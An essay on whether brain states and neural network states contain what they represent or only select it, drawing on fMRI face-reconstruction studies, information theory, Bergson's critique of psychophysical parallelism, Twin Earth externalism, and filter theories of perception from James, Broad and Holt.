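# Do Internal States Contain the Objects They Correlate With, or Only Select Them?

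## What it means for a state to contain an object, or to select it

When a person in a brain scanner recalls a face, the scanner records a pattern of activity that depends on which face it is. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether this pattern carries the content of the memory (the containment view) or only picks out content that something else holds, as a call number picks out a library book (the selection view). The same disagreement arises over brain activity during seeing, and over the numbers inside an artificial neural network while it processes a sentence or an image.

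VanRullen and Reddy (2019), in *Reconstructing faces from fMRI patterns using deep generative neural networks*, tested whether brain activity can show which face a person is imagining. Four men each looked at about 8,000 photographs of faces over twelve hours in the scanner. The researchers then fitted a linear map between each man's brain activity and a list of 1,024 numbers describing each face. The lists came from a neural network that they had trained on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and that could also turn a list back into a picture. Each man chose another face from a set of twenty, studied it outside the scanner, and later imagined it about fifty times, whenever a large grey square appeared on the screen. The researchers averaged his activity over those trials, converted the average into 1,024 numbers, and checked whether these were closer to the chosen face than to each of the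 other nineteen. With activity from the temporal part of the brain, they were closer to the chosen face in 84.2% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Activity from the other regions did no better than chance. The experiment was small, but later work with single cells points the same way. Caltech's *Imagine That* describes a study of April 2026 in which researchers recorded from neurons in the visual system of epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. Roughly 40% of the neurons became active again, with similar responses, when the patients imagined an object they had seen earlier.

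The match is therefore real but incomplete. According to *Reconstructing Spatiotemporal Trajectories of Visual Object Memories in the Human Brain*, recall brings back mainly the conceptual features of an object and only partly retraces the steps of perception. The match doesn't show whether a brain state contains the object or only selects it, because both experiments compare brain activity during recall with brain activity during sight. The two patterns would resemble each other if the one during sight were a copy of the object and the one during recall presumably a poorer copy, but also if the brain were using much the same address both times.

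### Terms

An internal state is the physical or numerical condition of a brain or an artificial network at a given time. An object is the thing or event that someone perceives or remembers, as distinct from any state that responds to it. In the scanner experiment, the object is the face in the photograph. An internal state is a correlate of an object, event or experience if the state varies reliably with it.

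Content is what a state represents, or presents to a subject. The vehicle is the physical or numerical item that carries the content. In a written weather report, the ink is the vehicle and the rain is the content. Both are hard to identify in a brain. In *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace finds molecules, synapses and whole ensembles of neurons among the rival candidates for the vehicle of a memory. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) discusses a neural state that correlates with faces, but also with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. Correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the state represents, and theories of content differ on what would.

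A store is whatever holds the content that a selecting state picks out. A decoder is any procedure that maps an internal state to a statement or picture of what the state represents. In the scanner experiment, the linear map and the network that draws the faces together form a decoder.

### Senses of "contain" and "select"

"Contain" can mean literal presence, as when a purse contains a coin. Hardly anyone claims that a brain contains a face in this sense. Kamitani and Shirakawa, who work on reconstructing images from brain activity, deny in *Phantom Evidence* (2026) that a brain holds any picture. They think it encodes, in a different format, what the person sees.

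A more serious claim is that the state copies the object's structure. The parts of a map are arranged roughly like the towns they represent, and early visual cortex has a similar layout, in which neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring points of the visual field. A set of states can also copy the relations among many objects, so that similar faces produce similar patterns.

The weakest claim is that the state carries enough information for a given decoder to recover the object. For example, someone who reads Hungarian can recover a recipe from a page written in Hungarian. Most decoding experiments establish only that the object is recoverable, and what a decoder recovers can differ from what the person experiences. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, cites work that decoded "imagined" content from the visual cortex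 of people with aphantasia, who cannot form voluntary mental images.

"Select" is just as loose. A state may gate content, letting it through or blocking it, and such a state need not vary with which content passes. A state may route content by fixing which source reaches which destination, in which case it varies with the object only to the extent that different objects arrive from different sources. Or a state may address content by specifying one item among many. An address must differ from item to item but need not resemble any of them. An index, as the term is used in memory research, is a state that addresses content.

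The difference between containing an object and selecting it affects what an experiment can rule out. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether the lateral parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that is active during recall, holds the recalled content or is merely more or less active as other regions reactivate that content. Lee and Kuhl (2016), in *Reconstructing Perceived and Retrieved Faces from Activity Patterns in Lateral Parietal Cortex*, obtained rough likenesses of remembered faces from one part of it, the angular gyrus. Activity that only rose and fell with recall would not allow this, but activity that served as an address, selecting a particular face stored elsewhere, might.

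### Eight pictures

Suppose a machine stores eight digital pictures, each one million bits long, and chooses one at random with equal probability. State A is the three-bit address of the chosen picture. State B is a full copy of that picture.

The usual measure of how closely a state follows a choice is mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication of 1948. It is the amount by which knowledge of the state reduces uncertainty about the choice:

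I(X; S) = H(X) − H(X | S)

Here X is the choice of picture and S is the state. H(X) is the uncertainty about the choice before anyone inspects the state, and H(X | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With eight equally likely pictures, H(X) is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, so three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. An observer who knows how the states correspond to the pictures can tell from either A or B which picture the machine chose, so H(X | S) is 0 in both cases. Both states therefore share exactly 3 bits with the choice. B's extra length makes no difference, because only eight of its 2^1,000,000 possible values occur.

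*Randomness* gives an example in which the only possible messages are the *Odyssey* and an invitation to go for a beer, so a single bit transmits the *Odyssey*. This works because the sender and receiver agreed on the alternatives beforehand, and the receiver already has the poem. Information in Shannon's sense also has nothing to do with meaning. Weaver points out in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information.

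Measuring how reliably a state varies with the picture therefore cannot distinguish A from B. A digit-by-digit comparison could, but it requires the experimenter to know the format, which is rarely possible with a brain. Intervention is also of limited help. Mace lists several criteria that neuroscientists use for vehicles, and two of them call for intervention: blocking the pattern should impair the behaviour that goes with the memory, and recreating the pattern should produce that behaviour. State A meets both, because erasing the address prevents any picture from appearing, and writing 101 into the machine makes the picture at 101 appear. These interventions establish that a state has causal effects, which a selection theorist can accept.

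In the scanner experiment, picking one face out of twenty takes at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The reconstructed faces were pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, but the 84.2% score measures only how well the brain activity narrowed down a list of twenty.

### Three tests and their limits

Unlike B, A depends on the store. In the removal test, an experimenter erases the eight pictures and tries to recover the chosen one from the state alone. B still gives the whole picture, but A gives only a number that no longer refers to any picture. In the substitution test, the experimenter overwrites the chosen picture with a different one without changing the state. A now leads to the new picture, while B still gives the old one. In the novelty test, the experimenter tries to convey a ninth picture that was never in the store. B can take a value that encodes it in full, but A cannot, because its eight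 values already refer to the eight stored pictures.

The removal test gives the wrong result if the decoder itself contains the content. A decoder that has memorised the eight pictures will turn 101 into a perfect image even when the machine's own store is empty, so the test will wrongly class A as a container. Something close to this has happened in brain research. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) re-examined two methods that use an image generator to produce photorealistic pictures from brain scans. For one method, they shuffled the brain data so that nothing about the original pictures remained. They then followed the method's original procedure, generating five images for each target and keeping the closest, and still got convincing pictures. In a further analysis, they left whole categories of picture, such as skiing, out of the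 decoder's training, and its accuracy at identifying the missing category was often 0%.

The reason lies in the form of the decoder. It uses linear regression to predict a list of picture features, and its prediction ŷ is always

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where each y is the feature list of one training picture and each m is a weight that depends on the brain scan. Whatever the brain does, the prediction is a mixture of features from the training set, and the generator then fills in the detail. Kamitani and Shirakawa state the general principle: once the scan is on record, no later processing can add information about what the person saw, unless knowledge of the right answer leaks in by another route. An experimenter who runs the removal test should therefore count the decoder among the possible stores, and check what it produces from a signal that carries nothing.

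Substitution has a related weakness. If the output stays the same, the state may carry the content, or the experimenter may have overlooked a second store. If the output changes, it should be the new item intact if the state is an address, but would more likely be garbage if the substitution damaged the decoder. Substitution is also difficult in brains, because changing the tissue that serves as the store may well disturb the state that was supposed to stay fixed.

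The novelty test can fail when an address is built from parts. Suppose a store holds ten pairs of eyes, ten noses, ten mouths and ten chins. A four-digit address, with one digit for each kind of part, can then select any of 10,000 faces, although the store holds only forty parts and no whole face. Shirakawa and colleagues describe a real decoder that also combines parts. Yoichi Miyawaki and colleagues built it to predict the brightness of each small patch in a grid of 10 by 10 black or white squares, and then to put the patches together. They trained it on only 400 random images, but it could in principle reconstruct any of the 2^100 possible ones, including letters of the alphabet. When the parts are this small, there is almost no difference between an address and a copy, because a list that picks black or white for each of the hundred squares completely describes the image.

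Failing the novelty test is no more decisive than passing it, because a decoder that can only mix its training pictures will miss a new picture even if the brain state carries it in full. The strict form of the test has also not yet been done for mental images. Zhang and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2026 and found that whenever researchers scored a reconstructed mental image against an actual image, the person had been recalling a picture seen before.

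### The compressed file

Many states fall between a bare address and a full copy. For example, a program might compress one of the million-bit pictures into a file of 200,000 bits. The file looks nothing like the picture and is useless without the decompression program, which rebuilds the picture from it exactly. The file passes all three tests, since it still yields the same picture after the original is erased or replaced, and the same program can handle a ninth picture. But some of the information needed to rebuild the picture is in the program, which uses general facts about pictures, for example that neighbouring points tend to have similar colours.

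Mutual information cannot describe this division of labour, because it concerns the choice among alternatives. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* makes the contrast explicit: a source with only two messages has at most 1 bit of Shannon information, however complex each message is. The complexity of an individual message needs a different measure. Its Kolmogorov complexity, as *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains, is the minimum number of bits from which that particular message can be reconstructed. It follows that if a decoder D turns a state s into a picture x, then, up to a small correction,

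length of s + length of D ≥ K(x)

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the picture, and D includes every store that the decoder consults. For a picture without any regularity, K(x) is about a million bits. If the state has three bits, the decoder and its stores must supply practically all the rest. If the state has a million bits, the decoder can be trivial.

Suppose the decompression program's author adds a library of common textures, then a library of noses, and finally the eight pictures themselves. The compressed files can shrink at each stage, until each needs only three bits. Each file is then just an address that picks out one of the stored pictures, but there was no point at which containment stopped and selection began. The face decoder of VanRullen and Reddy belongs somewhere in the middle of this range, because brain activity supplied estimates of 1,024 numbers, while a network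 trained on 202,599 celebrity photographs supplied what faces look like in general.

### The two views

Containment theorists claim that a state carries what is particular to its object, so that a general-purpose decoder can recover this without consulting another record of the object. The claim does not require pictures in the head, and it allows that a state needs something to interpret it. The results for faces that the men actually saw give the claim some support. None of the twenty test faces were in the decoder's training data, but it still picked the right one out of twenty 65% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Arbitrary labels would not have made this possible, although an address built from parts could have.

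A selection theorist accepts the correlations, and usually accepts that brain damage can abolish recall, but denies that the correlated state carries the content itself. If someone tears a card out of a library catalogue, readers may never find the book again, but the book is still on the shelf.

Selection theorists differ over where the store is. It may be other tissue in the same brain, in which case one region can select an object that the brain as a whole contains. In an artificial network, it may be the weights or the input. Henri Bergson, the French philosopher who argued for selection most fully, placed it outside the brain, in the world for perception and in the past for memory. Which tests are possible depends on the store. An engineer can erase or overwrite a network's weights, and a neuroscientist can, with more difficulty, alter tissue. Nobody can do either to the past, so the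 case for Bergson's account of memory has to rest on something other than the removal and substitution tests.

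## The parallelism thesis and Bergson's argument against it

Nobody can experiment on the past, so Bergson needed other kinds of argument, and the most general of them is purely logical. He presented it in a paper read to the International Congress of Philosophy in Geneva in 1904, which appears in English as "Brain and Thought: A Philosophical Illusion" in *Mind-Energy* (Bergson, 1920). The paper tries to show that a strong form of the containment view contradicts itself. If it does, no brain scan could support it. Bergson adds that the argument does not depend on his own theory of what the brain does, so a reader could accept it and still reject the idea that the past survives outside the brain.

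### Three versions of the thesis

The paper argues against the parallelism thesis, the claim that a brain state is equivalent to the mental state that goes with it. Bergson states the thesis in three ways and treats them as interchangeable. In the determination version, a given brain state brings with it one definite mental state. In the readability version, a superhuman intelligence that watched every atom in a person's brain, and had the key linking brain events to mental ones, could read there everything in the person's consciousness. In the translation version, consciousness expresses only what is going on in the brain, in a different language.

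Bergson meant the parallelism thesis to cover theories that philosophers usually keep apart. *Henri Bergson and the Mind Body Problem* (Gare, 2020) quotes a passage from Bergson's *Matter and Memory* (1896) that groups two of them together. One treats thought as a mere function of the brain, and the other treats brain states and mental states as two versions of the same original. On either theory, someone who could observe a person's brain and had the key to matching its states with mental states would know every detail of that person's mind.

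But the three versions require different things. In the machine with eight stored pictures, the three-bit address determines which picture appears, as long as nobody alters the store. An observer whose key lists the picture at each address can also read the picture off the address. The address therefore satisfies the determination and readability versions without containing any picture. It fails the translation version only if the translator may not consult the list. So a selection theorist could accept much of what Bergson attacks.

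Bergson also objects that physiologists inherited parallelism from Descartes, through the medical philosophers of the eighteenth century, rather than discovering it. He calls it an excellent rule for research, because physiologists shouldn't decide in advance where their explanations will stop, but he considers it metaphysics when stated as fact. He may be right about the history, but a thesis with a metaphysical origin can still be true.

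### Two notations

According to Bergson, philosophers can describe external objects in two ways, which he calls notation-systems. In the idealist notation, an object has only the properties that appear, or could appear, to a consciousness, and the real world is divided into objects exactly as it appears to be. In the realist notation, matter exists independently of anyone's idea of it, each appearance has a hidden cause, and the divisions between objects depend on how we perceive. His translator uses "presentation" for what appears to a consciousness.

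Bergson asks the reader to accept these definitions as conventions and does not insist that they fit everyone who has been an idealist or a realist. The idealist definition suits George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher for whom objects are ideas in a mind. Bergson needs only that the two definitions exclude each other. The idealist notation allows a thing to be identical with its presentation and the realist notation forbids it, so nobody may apply both to the same object at the same time.

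### The part and the whole

Suppose that someone is looking round a room. Light from the furniture reaches the retina, and signals along the optic nerve set atoms moving in the visual part of the brain. For a parallelist, these movements determine what the person sees, and the furniture matters only as their cause. If a magic wand abolished the furniture but preserved the movements, the person would notice nothing. In the idealist notation, Bergson objects, this leads to a contradiction:

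1. A thing is nothing over and above what appears, or could appear, of it.
2. The brain is one such thing among others, so its movements are a small part of the whole presentation.
3. According to the parallelism thesis, these movements are equivalent to the whole presentation.
4. A part is therefore equivalent to the whole that includes it.

Bergson does not deny that the brain is indispensable, or that an injury to it can destroy some or all of what a person perceives. But in this notation the brain can only receive the influence of other things and prepare the body's reaction to them.

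The conclusion is absurd if "equivalent" means "identical", but a part can encode a whole without including it. The map in a town hall is part of the town, and anyone who can read maps can find every street on it. A map that showed every detail would have to show itself, with a smaller map inside that one, and so on without end. Even this is not contradictory on an ideal continuous surface. The rule

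f(x) = x/1000

pairs every point on a line from 0 to 1 with its own point on the stretch from 0 to 0.001, so the small part corresponds to the whole point for point. A brain is finite, and a finite part cannot distinguish all the states of a whole that has more possible states than it does. But a parallelist can live with that limit, because a glance round a room takes in very little of what is there.

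Bergson's partial answer is that in the idealist notation, a dance of atoms is only a dance of atoms. Similarly, a map is only ink until somebody reads it. This is a fair reply to a parallelist who thinks the movements generate the sight of the room without any interpretation, but it doesn't affect the readability version, which supplies both a reader and a key.

The phrase "the whole presentation" also changes meaning between the second premise and the third. The brain is part of everything that could appear to anyone, but a parallelist equates a brain state with what one person perceives at one moment. A woman looking at a lamp doesn't see her own neurons, so the movements in her visual cortex are not part of her visual field. If a surgeon showed her the surface of her brain in a mirror, her visual field would include some of her brain, but that is no more paradoxical than a camera photographing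 itself.

The argument does work against anyone who holds that the brain produces the entire material world. Murayama, in *Bergson's Arguments for Matter as Images in Matter and Memory*, identifies Arthur Schopenhauer as a likely target, because Schopenhauer wrote that everything material has passed through the machinery of the brain. The brain is itself material, so on this view it would have to produce itself.

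*Matter and Memory* contains an earlier version of the argument. It starts from Bergson's theory that matter consists of "images", which exist independently of any mind but have the colours and other qualities that people perceive. He argues that the brain cannot produce the material world because it is one image in that world, and a part cannot produce the whole. Murayama reports an objection by the philosopher A. R. Lacey that this appears to beg the question. Murayama agrees that it would if Bergson were trying to prove that matter consists of images, but thinks he was addressing readers who had already granted this and still credited the brain with a special power. The 1904 paper avoids the problem by letting the opponent choose a notation, but its argument does not work against an opponent who accepts neither definition.

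### The relation and its terms

A parallelist who chooses the realist notation can say that a brain state has hidden powers, among them the power to produce or express a presentation. Bergson replies that the brain state then loses its independence:

1. The boundaries that we perceive between objects are artificial. In reality everything acts on everything else, and a thing's properties consist in its relations with the rest.
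2. A brain state therefore owes all its properties, and its existence, to what surrounds it, including the objects perceived.
3. The presentation therefore depends on the brain state and the objects together, as one indivisible block.
4. According to the parallelism thesis, the brain state on its own, detached from the objects, is equivalent to the presentation.
5. A relation between two terms is therefore equivalent to one of them.

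Few realists would accept the first premise. Bergson drew on physics to support it, and Gare quotes him on Michael Faraday, who thought of an atom as a centre of force whose lines extend through all of space. But things that interact still have local states. In classical field theory, the values of the fields and the positions and velocities of the particles inside a skull describe its physical condition at that moment, whatever caused them. A physicist needs to know about the surroundings only to predict what will happen next.

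The second premise confuses what first causes a brain state with what keeps it in existence. A footprint remains after the foot that made it has gone. Brain states can also outlast the objects that first caused them, or return without them, as they did when the men in the scanner imagined faces. Bergson could correctly answer that a brain always needs some surroundings, such as a supply of blood and oxygen, but the magic wand removes the furniture, not the blood supply. The contradiction follows only if a brain state depends on the objects it presents for as long as it lasts, and nothing in the physics of interaction requires that.

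### The charge of switching

Bergson thinks that parallelists overlook the contradiction because they keep changing notation. They start with the brain as a presentation, the object an anatomist sees, which has definite edges and lies among other objects. They then credit it with a hidden power to produce all the other presentations, which is possible only in the realist notation. When someone objects that nothing in that notation exists separately, they go back to the brain with definite edges. They switch so quickly that they believe they are using a single consistent description. The wording of the problem also encourages the mistake, since "brain" suggests a thing and "thought" an idea.

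Bergson thinks realists can hardly avoid this, because any statement about a particular neuron already divides reality along the lines that appear in perception. The dilemma is weakest here, since a realist can say that a neuron exists whether or not anyone looks at it, and that a microscope shows its edges roughly where they are. The neuron's appearance is then a good guide to the neuron without being identical to it, whereas Bergson's definition of idealism requires the two to be identical. Most scientists work somewhere between believing that things are only what appears and believing that their apparent boundaries are all artificial, and the two notations leave no room for that position.

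### Solidarity and equivalence

The paper is more convincing on why people find parallelism attractive. Bergson mentions four ideas that support it. People picture a miniature world in the cortex, like the image in a camera obscura, because the scene before them seems to move with them. They assume that all causation is mechanical, so that if ideas lead to actions, the brain that starts the actions must hold the equivalent of the ideas. They strip perception of its colours until only moving points remain, and then give these points powers they would never have given the full perception. He compares this to supposing that a coin could buy anything once the mark of its value had worn off. Finally, they see that mind and brain depend on each other as wholes and infer that every part of one matches a part of the other.

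Bergson's main answer to the assumption about causation is that it goes back to the Cartesians, but the assumption deserves a better answer. Someone who remembers a telephone number can dial it. If physical causes fully explain the movements of the finger, something physical must determine which number they dial. This could be a complete copy of the number in one brain region, or an address that leads to other tissue. An address that leads to the past would work only if the past can act on the brain, and then present physical causes do not fully explain the movements.

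Bergson uses the example of a screw to argue against the inference from wholes to parts. Whether a machine runs may depend on a single screw, but it doesn't follow that each part of the screw corresponds to a part of the machine, or that the screw is equivalent to the machine. He calls this kind of dependence "solidarity". He had made the same point in *Matière et mémoire* (1896) with a coat hanging on a nail. The coat falls if someone pulls out the nail, but the shape of the nail does not reveal the shape of the coat.

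This is a sound objection to one common use of brain injuries as evidence. If damage to a region abolishes a memory, the memory needed either that region or something that passed through it, and the injury alone doesn't show which. Decoding experiments provide different evidence. The activity in the scanner differed according to the face, whereas a nail has the same shape whatever hangs on it, so the experiments show more than solidarity but less than equivalence. In a 1911 lecture, also in *Mind-Energy*, Bergson makes a comparison that better suits the selection view. He likens the brain to a commutator, a switch that sends an incoming current to one motor mechanism or another. The switch's position varies with the connection it makes, although the switch contains nothing of what lies at the other end.

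In *The False Problem of Consciousness*, which they call a "minority report", Gomez-Marin and Arnau (2020) revive Bergson's whole argument and apply it to present-day neuroscience. They object that neuroscientists treat it as settled that the brain produces consciousness and ask only how. They restate the dilemma in two diagrams. In the idealist one, the brain produces a world that contains the brain. In the realist one, the brain is inseparable from the world, yet must produce the world after being cut off from it. They conclude that consciousness cannot be brain activity, and compare their reasoning to Gödel's impossibility proofs in mathematics and Bell's in physics.

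The comparison with Gödel makes the argument look stronger than it is, since logicians accept the assumptions of his theorem and few neuroscientists would accept Bergson's definition of realism. Gomez-Marin and Arnau also apply an argument about equivalence to claims about production, but the liver produces bile without being equivalent to it. A neuroscientist who thinks that brain activity produces the experience of a tree need not think that it produces the tree. The diagrams are a fairer objection to the popular claim that the brain constructs reality, if "reality" is meant to include the brain.

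They are right that no data demonstrate equivalence. But their claim that experiments show only a certain solidarity between mind and body was already too weak in 2020, because researchers had by then reconstructed rough likenesses of individual remembered faces from brain activity. They recommend Bergson's theory of images as a way forward. Blanco-Pérez (2018), in *Henri Bergson*, finds no clear solution to the mind-body problem in Bergson's account of mind and matter.

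### Supervenience

Many philosophers who think that the mind depends wholly on the brain do not claim equivalence. They claim only that the mental supervenes on the physical, which means that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. If P(x) is the complete brain state of a person x, and M(x) is that person's mental state, supervenience on the brain is the condition that, for any x and y,

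if P(x) = P(y), then M(x) = M(y).

The average height of a school class supervenes on the pupils' heights in this sense, because it cannot change unless a pupil's height changes or the class gains or loses a pupil. But many different sets of heights give the same average, so nobody can work out the heights from the average alone. Similarly, two brains that differ by a few molecules may well support exactly the same headache. Equivalence would require a match in both directions, and the translation version of the thesis also requires shared content.

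Supervenience is close to Bergson's determination version, and neither side of his dilemma refutes it. Sometimes a whole varies only when a particular part does, even though that part is not the whole and would not survive alone. In the eight-picture machine, for example, while the store stays fixed, the picture on the screen cannot change unless the address does. Once the store can change, the picture no longer supervenes on the address. So a philosopher who places the store outside the brain can accept that content supervenes on the brain and the store together, but not, in general, on the brain alone.

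Bergson holds nearly the reverse of supervenience. He writes that a mental state determines the brain state that accompanies it, but that many different mental states can accompany the same brain state. In symbols, if M(x) = M(y), then P(x) = P(y). He accepts the consequence that the brain state never varies without some variation in consciousness. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, since neurons that regulate breathing change their firing all night without the sleeper noticing. He would presumably have to restrict "brain state" to the activity that matters for consciousness.

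### Twin Earth

In the realist half of the dilemma, Bergson argued that a presentation is a function of the brain state and the objects together, not of the brain state alone. Philosophers now defend a similar claim called externalism about content, the view that what an internal state represents depends partly on the person's surroundings or history.

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for it in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, identical to Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has an atom-for-atom double on Twin Earth. (The doubles couldn't match exactly because human bodies contain water, but Putnam had another version with two metals that avoids this problem.) When Oscar talks about water, he is talking about H₂O,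 while his double, using the same word in the same internal state, is talking about XYZ. If Oscar were given a glass of XYZ and called it water, he would be mistaken. Putnam concluded that a speaker's internal state doesn't determine what their words refer to. Tyler Burge and others extended the conclusion from words to thoughts.

If Putnam is right, the content of a thought about water does not supervene on the brain, and the translation version of parallelism is false for such thoughts. But Bergson could not have used Putnam's argument, because it requires that Oscar and his double can be in the same brain state in different surroundings, and Bergson's realist premise is that a brain state has no properties apart from its surroundings. Externalism also doesn't support Bergson in the magic wand case. Most externalists think that history helps to fix content, so that Oscar could still think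 about water if all the water in the world suddenly vanished.

Twin Earth resembles the substitution test in that the internal state stays the same while its surroundings and what it refers to change. This is not enough to establish selection. A photograph of one of two identical twins contains the details of a face, so it is more than an address, but which twin it depicts depends on who stood in front of the camera.

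Internalists, who think the content that matters to psychology depends only on what is inside the person, use this distinction. They grant that reference depends on the surroundings and call it wide content. But Oscar and his double both go to the tap when thirsty, and both expect something clear and drinkable. Internalists attribute this to a narrow content the two men share, and argue that psychology needs it because the immediate causes of Oscar's movements are inside him. Many would add that the liquid looks the same to both men, so visual experience, unlike reference, may depend on the brain alone.

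The difficulty is to say what narrow content is. A description such as "the clear liquid that people drink" is no help if the meaning of "liquid" and "drink" also depends on the surroundings. In the 1980s Jerry Fodor proposed to treat narrow content as a function that yields a wide content once the surroundings are given:

N(Earth) = H₂O and N(Twin Earth) = XYZ.

An address works the same way, because 101 yields a picture only once the store is given. So an internalist who follows Fodor gets a narrow content that depends only on the brain, but it looks more like a selector than a container. A containment theorist would need a richer narrow content, closer to the photograph in detail.

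### One brain state for many thoughts

In Twin Earth cases, too, one brain state accompanies two different thoughts, but in two people who live in different surroundings. Bergson went further. He thought that one person, in one place, could have any of many different recollections while in the same brain state, because the brain state sketches only the beginnings of a bodily reaction, and many recollections could lead to the same reaction. Gomez-Marin and Arnau similarly compare the relation between brain state and thought to that between a conductor's baton and a symphony, since the baton's movements convey only part of the symphony.

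Whether the claim is true depends on how finely one describes the brain state. If "the same state" means the same readiness to act, the claim is surely true, since a person can remember two different breakfasts while equally ready to get up from a chair. It is also true if "the same state" means the same scanner image, since each point in the image averages over many neurons. But supervenience concerns the complete physical state, so the claim is no objection to it if the description leaves out a difference in the brain. Nobody knows how to put a brain into the same complete state twice, so direct observation cannot settle whether the claim holds for complete states.

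The suggestion that the brain state records only a motor reaction is easier to test, and the evidence so far is against it. The men in the scanner had the same task for every face they imagined, and no face called for a different movement, yet activity in the temporal part of the brain still differed from face to face. Bergson could suppose that each face prompts its own slight, unfinished movement, but then the movements would have to vary about as much as the faces, and one brain state would no longer fit many recollections. He also thought that evidence from disorders of recall could support his conclusion without this logical argument.

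## Perception: whether the brain produces what is seen or picks it out

Bergson's account of recall rests on a theory of perception, which he set out in the opening chapter of *Matter and Memory*. The selection view is easier to state and test for perception than for recall, because the brain would select from the scene in front of the perceiver rather than from the past. Others have since defended versions of this view. They all deny that the brain produces what a person sees, but they disagree about what it selects and from where.

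### The useful part of matter

Bergson, in *Matter and Memory*, compares the brain to a telephone exchange, which connects calls or makes them wait but adds nothing to them. His evidence is anatomical. In a reflex, a signal from the skin goes to the spinal cord and straight out to a muscle. In voluntary action, the signal goes up to the brain first and then comes back to the same motor cells in the cord. Bergson thought this detour gave the animal a choice, since the signal could now reach any of many muscles, but he saw no reason why it should also turn the signal into a picture of the world.

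Bergson found support in simpler animals for his view that perception serves action. An animal that must react at once, on contact, needs little more than touch. Animals that can delay their reactions also see and hear, and so perceive things further away. He concluded that we perceive only those aspects of things that matter to what we might do. The brain therefore selects a part of matter from the whole material world, all of which acts on the body at every moment. If there is a photograph, he writes, it has already been taken at every point of space, and a living body supplies only the dark screen that makes it visible.

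Physics gives some support to Bergson's claim that the brain adds nothing to what is seen. Light from every visible surface in a room crosses every point in the room, which is why a pinhole camera works wherever someone puts it. The information a person gets by looking is therefore there before anyone looks. But the same pattern of light could come from a small chair nearby or a large one further off, and something has to settle which. Bergson's claim also applies only to what he calls pure perception, which a being without memory would have and which he admits nobody has. Ordinary perception is full of memories, and in most cases they replace what the senses supply. His theory of how people actually see therefore depends on his theory of memory.

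### Filters and prisms

In *Human Immortality* (1898), William James was defending life after death, not a theory of vision. He granted that thought is a function of the brain but pointed out that "function" has several meanings. A kettle produces steam, while the trigger of a crossbow releases the string by removing an obstacle. A prism sends light along a particular path, and the keys of an organ let air from the wind chest into particular pipes. James called these last two functions transmissive and suggested that the brain's is too. On this view, the brain lets through consciousness from a reality behind the physical world. When a brain stops working, its stream of consciousness disappears from this world, but the source remains.

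James argued that scientists can't tell whether the brain produces consciousness or transmits it, because they observe only that mind and brain vary together. An experiment did help to decide the similar question about prisms. Isaac Newton passed a single colour from one prism through a second, found that the colour didn't change, and inferred that a prism separates colours already in sunlight. He could do this because he had access to the light on both sides of the prism. Nobody has access to James's source of consciousness, so the difficulty lies in his theory rather than in science generally. James replied, correctly, that nobody can explain how a brain produces consciousness either, but his theory leaves the passage of consciousness through the brain just as mysterious and also requires a second world for it to come from.

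The organ is also an awkward comparison because the air in the chest is the same whatever the organist plays, while the tune depends on the keys and pipes. If the brain is like the keys, a containment theorist could accept that consciousness comes from elsewhere, because everything that distinguishes seeing a lamp from seeing a dog would still come from the brain.

In *The Relevance of Psychical Research to Philosophy* (1949), C. D. Broad recommended a theory like Bergson's, in which the brain and sense organs are mainly "eliminative and not productive". In this version, each person could in principle remember everything that has ever happened to them and perceive everything happening anywhere in the universe, including things that send no signal to the sense organs. The brain selects the small part likely to be useful and shuts out the rest.

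Broad wanted this because he believed that experiments had established telepathy and knowledge of the future. His main example was Samuel Soal's experiments with Basil Shackleton, who seemed to know which picture of an animal another person would look at a few seconds later. Broad put the odds against chance at billions to one and had no doubt that Soal had reported the results correctly. In 1978 Betty Markwick showed that Soal had tampered with them. His lists of supposedly random targets contained extra digits that nearly always coincided with Shackleton's successes, and without them the scores fell to about chance. Soal's fraud does not implicate the other experimenters Broad cited, but other laboratories cannot reliably repeat their results. James, too, counted apparitions and the performances of mediums as evidence for transmission. These problems with the evidence remove most of Broad's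 reason for preferring the filter theory, but they do not refute it.

Brain injuries also count against him. If the brain mainly shut things out, damage to it should sometimes let more in. Instead, people who lose part of the primary visual cortex go blind in the corresponding part of the visual field. James's version escapes this objection because he supposed that brain activity lowers the barrier to consciousness, so less activity means less consciousness. But his transmission theory then makes the same predictions as the theory that the brain produces consciousness.

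### The searchlight

The American psychologist Edwin Holt explained perception without positing a hidden world. *The Concept of Consciousness* (1914) describes a navigator who sweeps a searchlight over the sea at night, lighting up waves, buoys and the near sides of other ships. The surfaces lit during the night form a selection that depends on how the navigator moves the lamp, but they are not inside the lamp and would exist without it. Holt thought that a mind is a selection of this kind. A nervous system picks out features of its surroundings by responding to them, and the person is conscious of those features themselves, out where they appear to be.

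Holt also proposed testing what an animal is conscious of by looking for a specific response, meaning a reaction it has to one thing and to nothing else. To learn whether a mouse perceives a certain colour, an experimenter shows it that colour at every brightness, shows it other colours at the same brightnesses, and looks for a reaction that occurs only with the first. This is a good control, but it shows only that some state of the mouse reliably correlates with the colour. That state could be an inner copy of the colour or an address that only picks it out. The criterion is also very broad, since plants respond specifically to the direction and intensity of light, and Holt accepted that this meets his definition of knowing.

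### Sampling appearances

Mark Johnston (2007), in *Objective mind and the objectivity of our minds*, argued that minds sample what is present rather than produce it. On his view, a thing's many ways of appearing belong to it whether or not anyone perceives them. He returned to the idea in *Saving God* (2009), and one review of that book gives the example of a white sphere on the floor. A person can see it as a ping-pong ball or as a beautiful object, and a cat can perhaps see it as prey. In each case, the brain selects one of the many appearances the sphere has.

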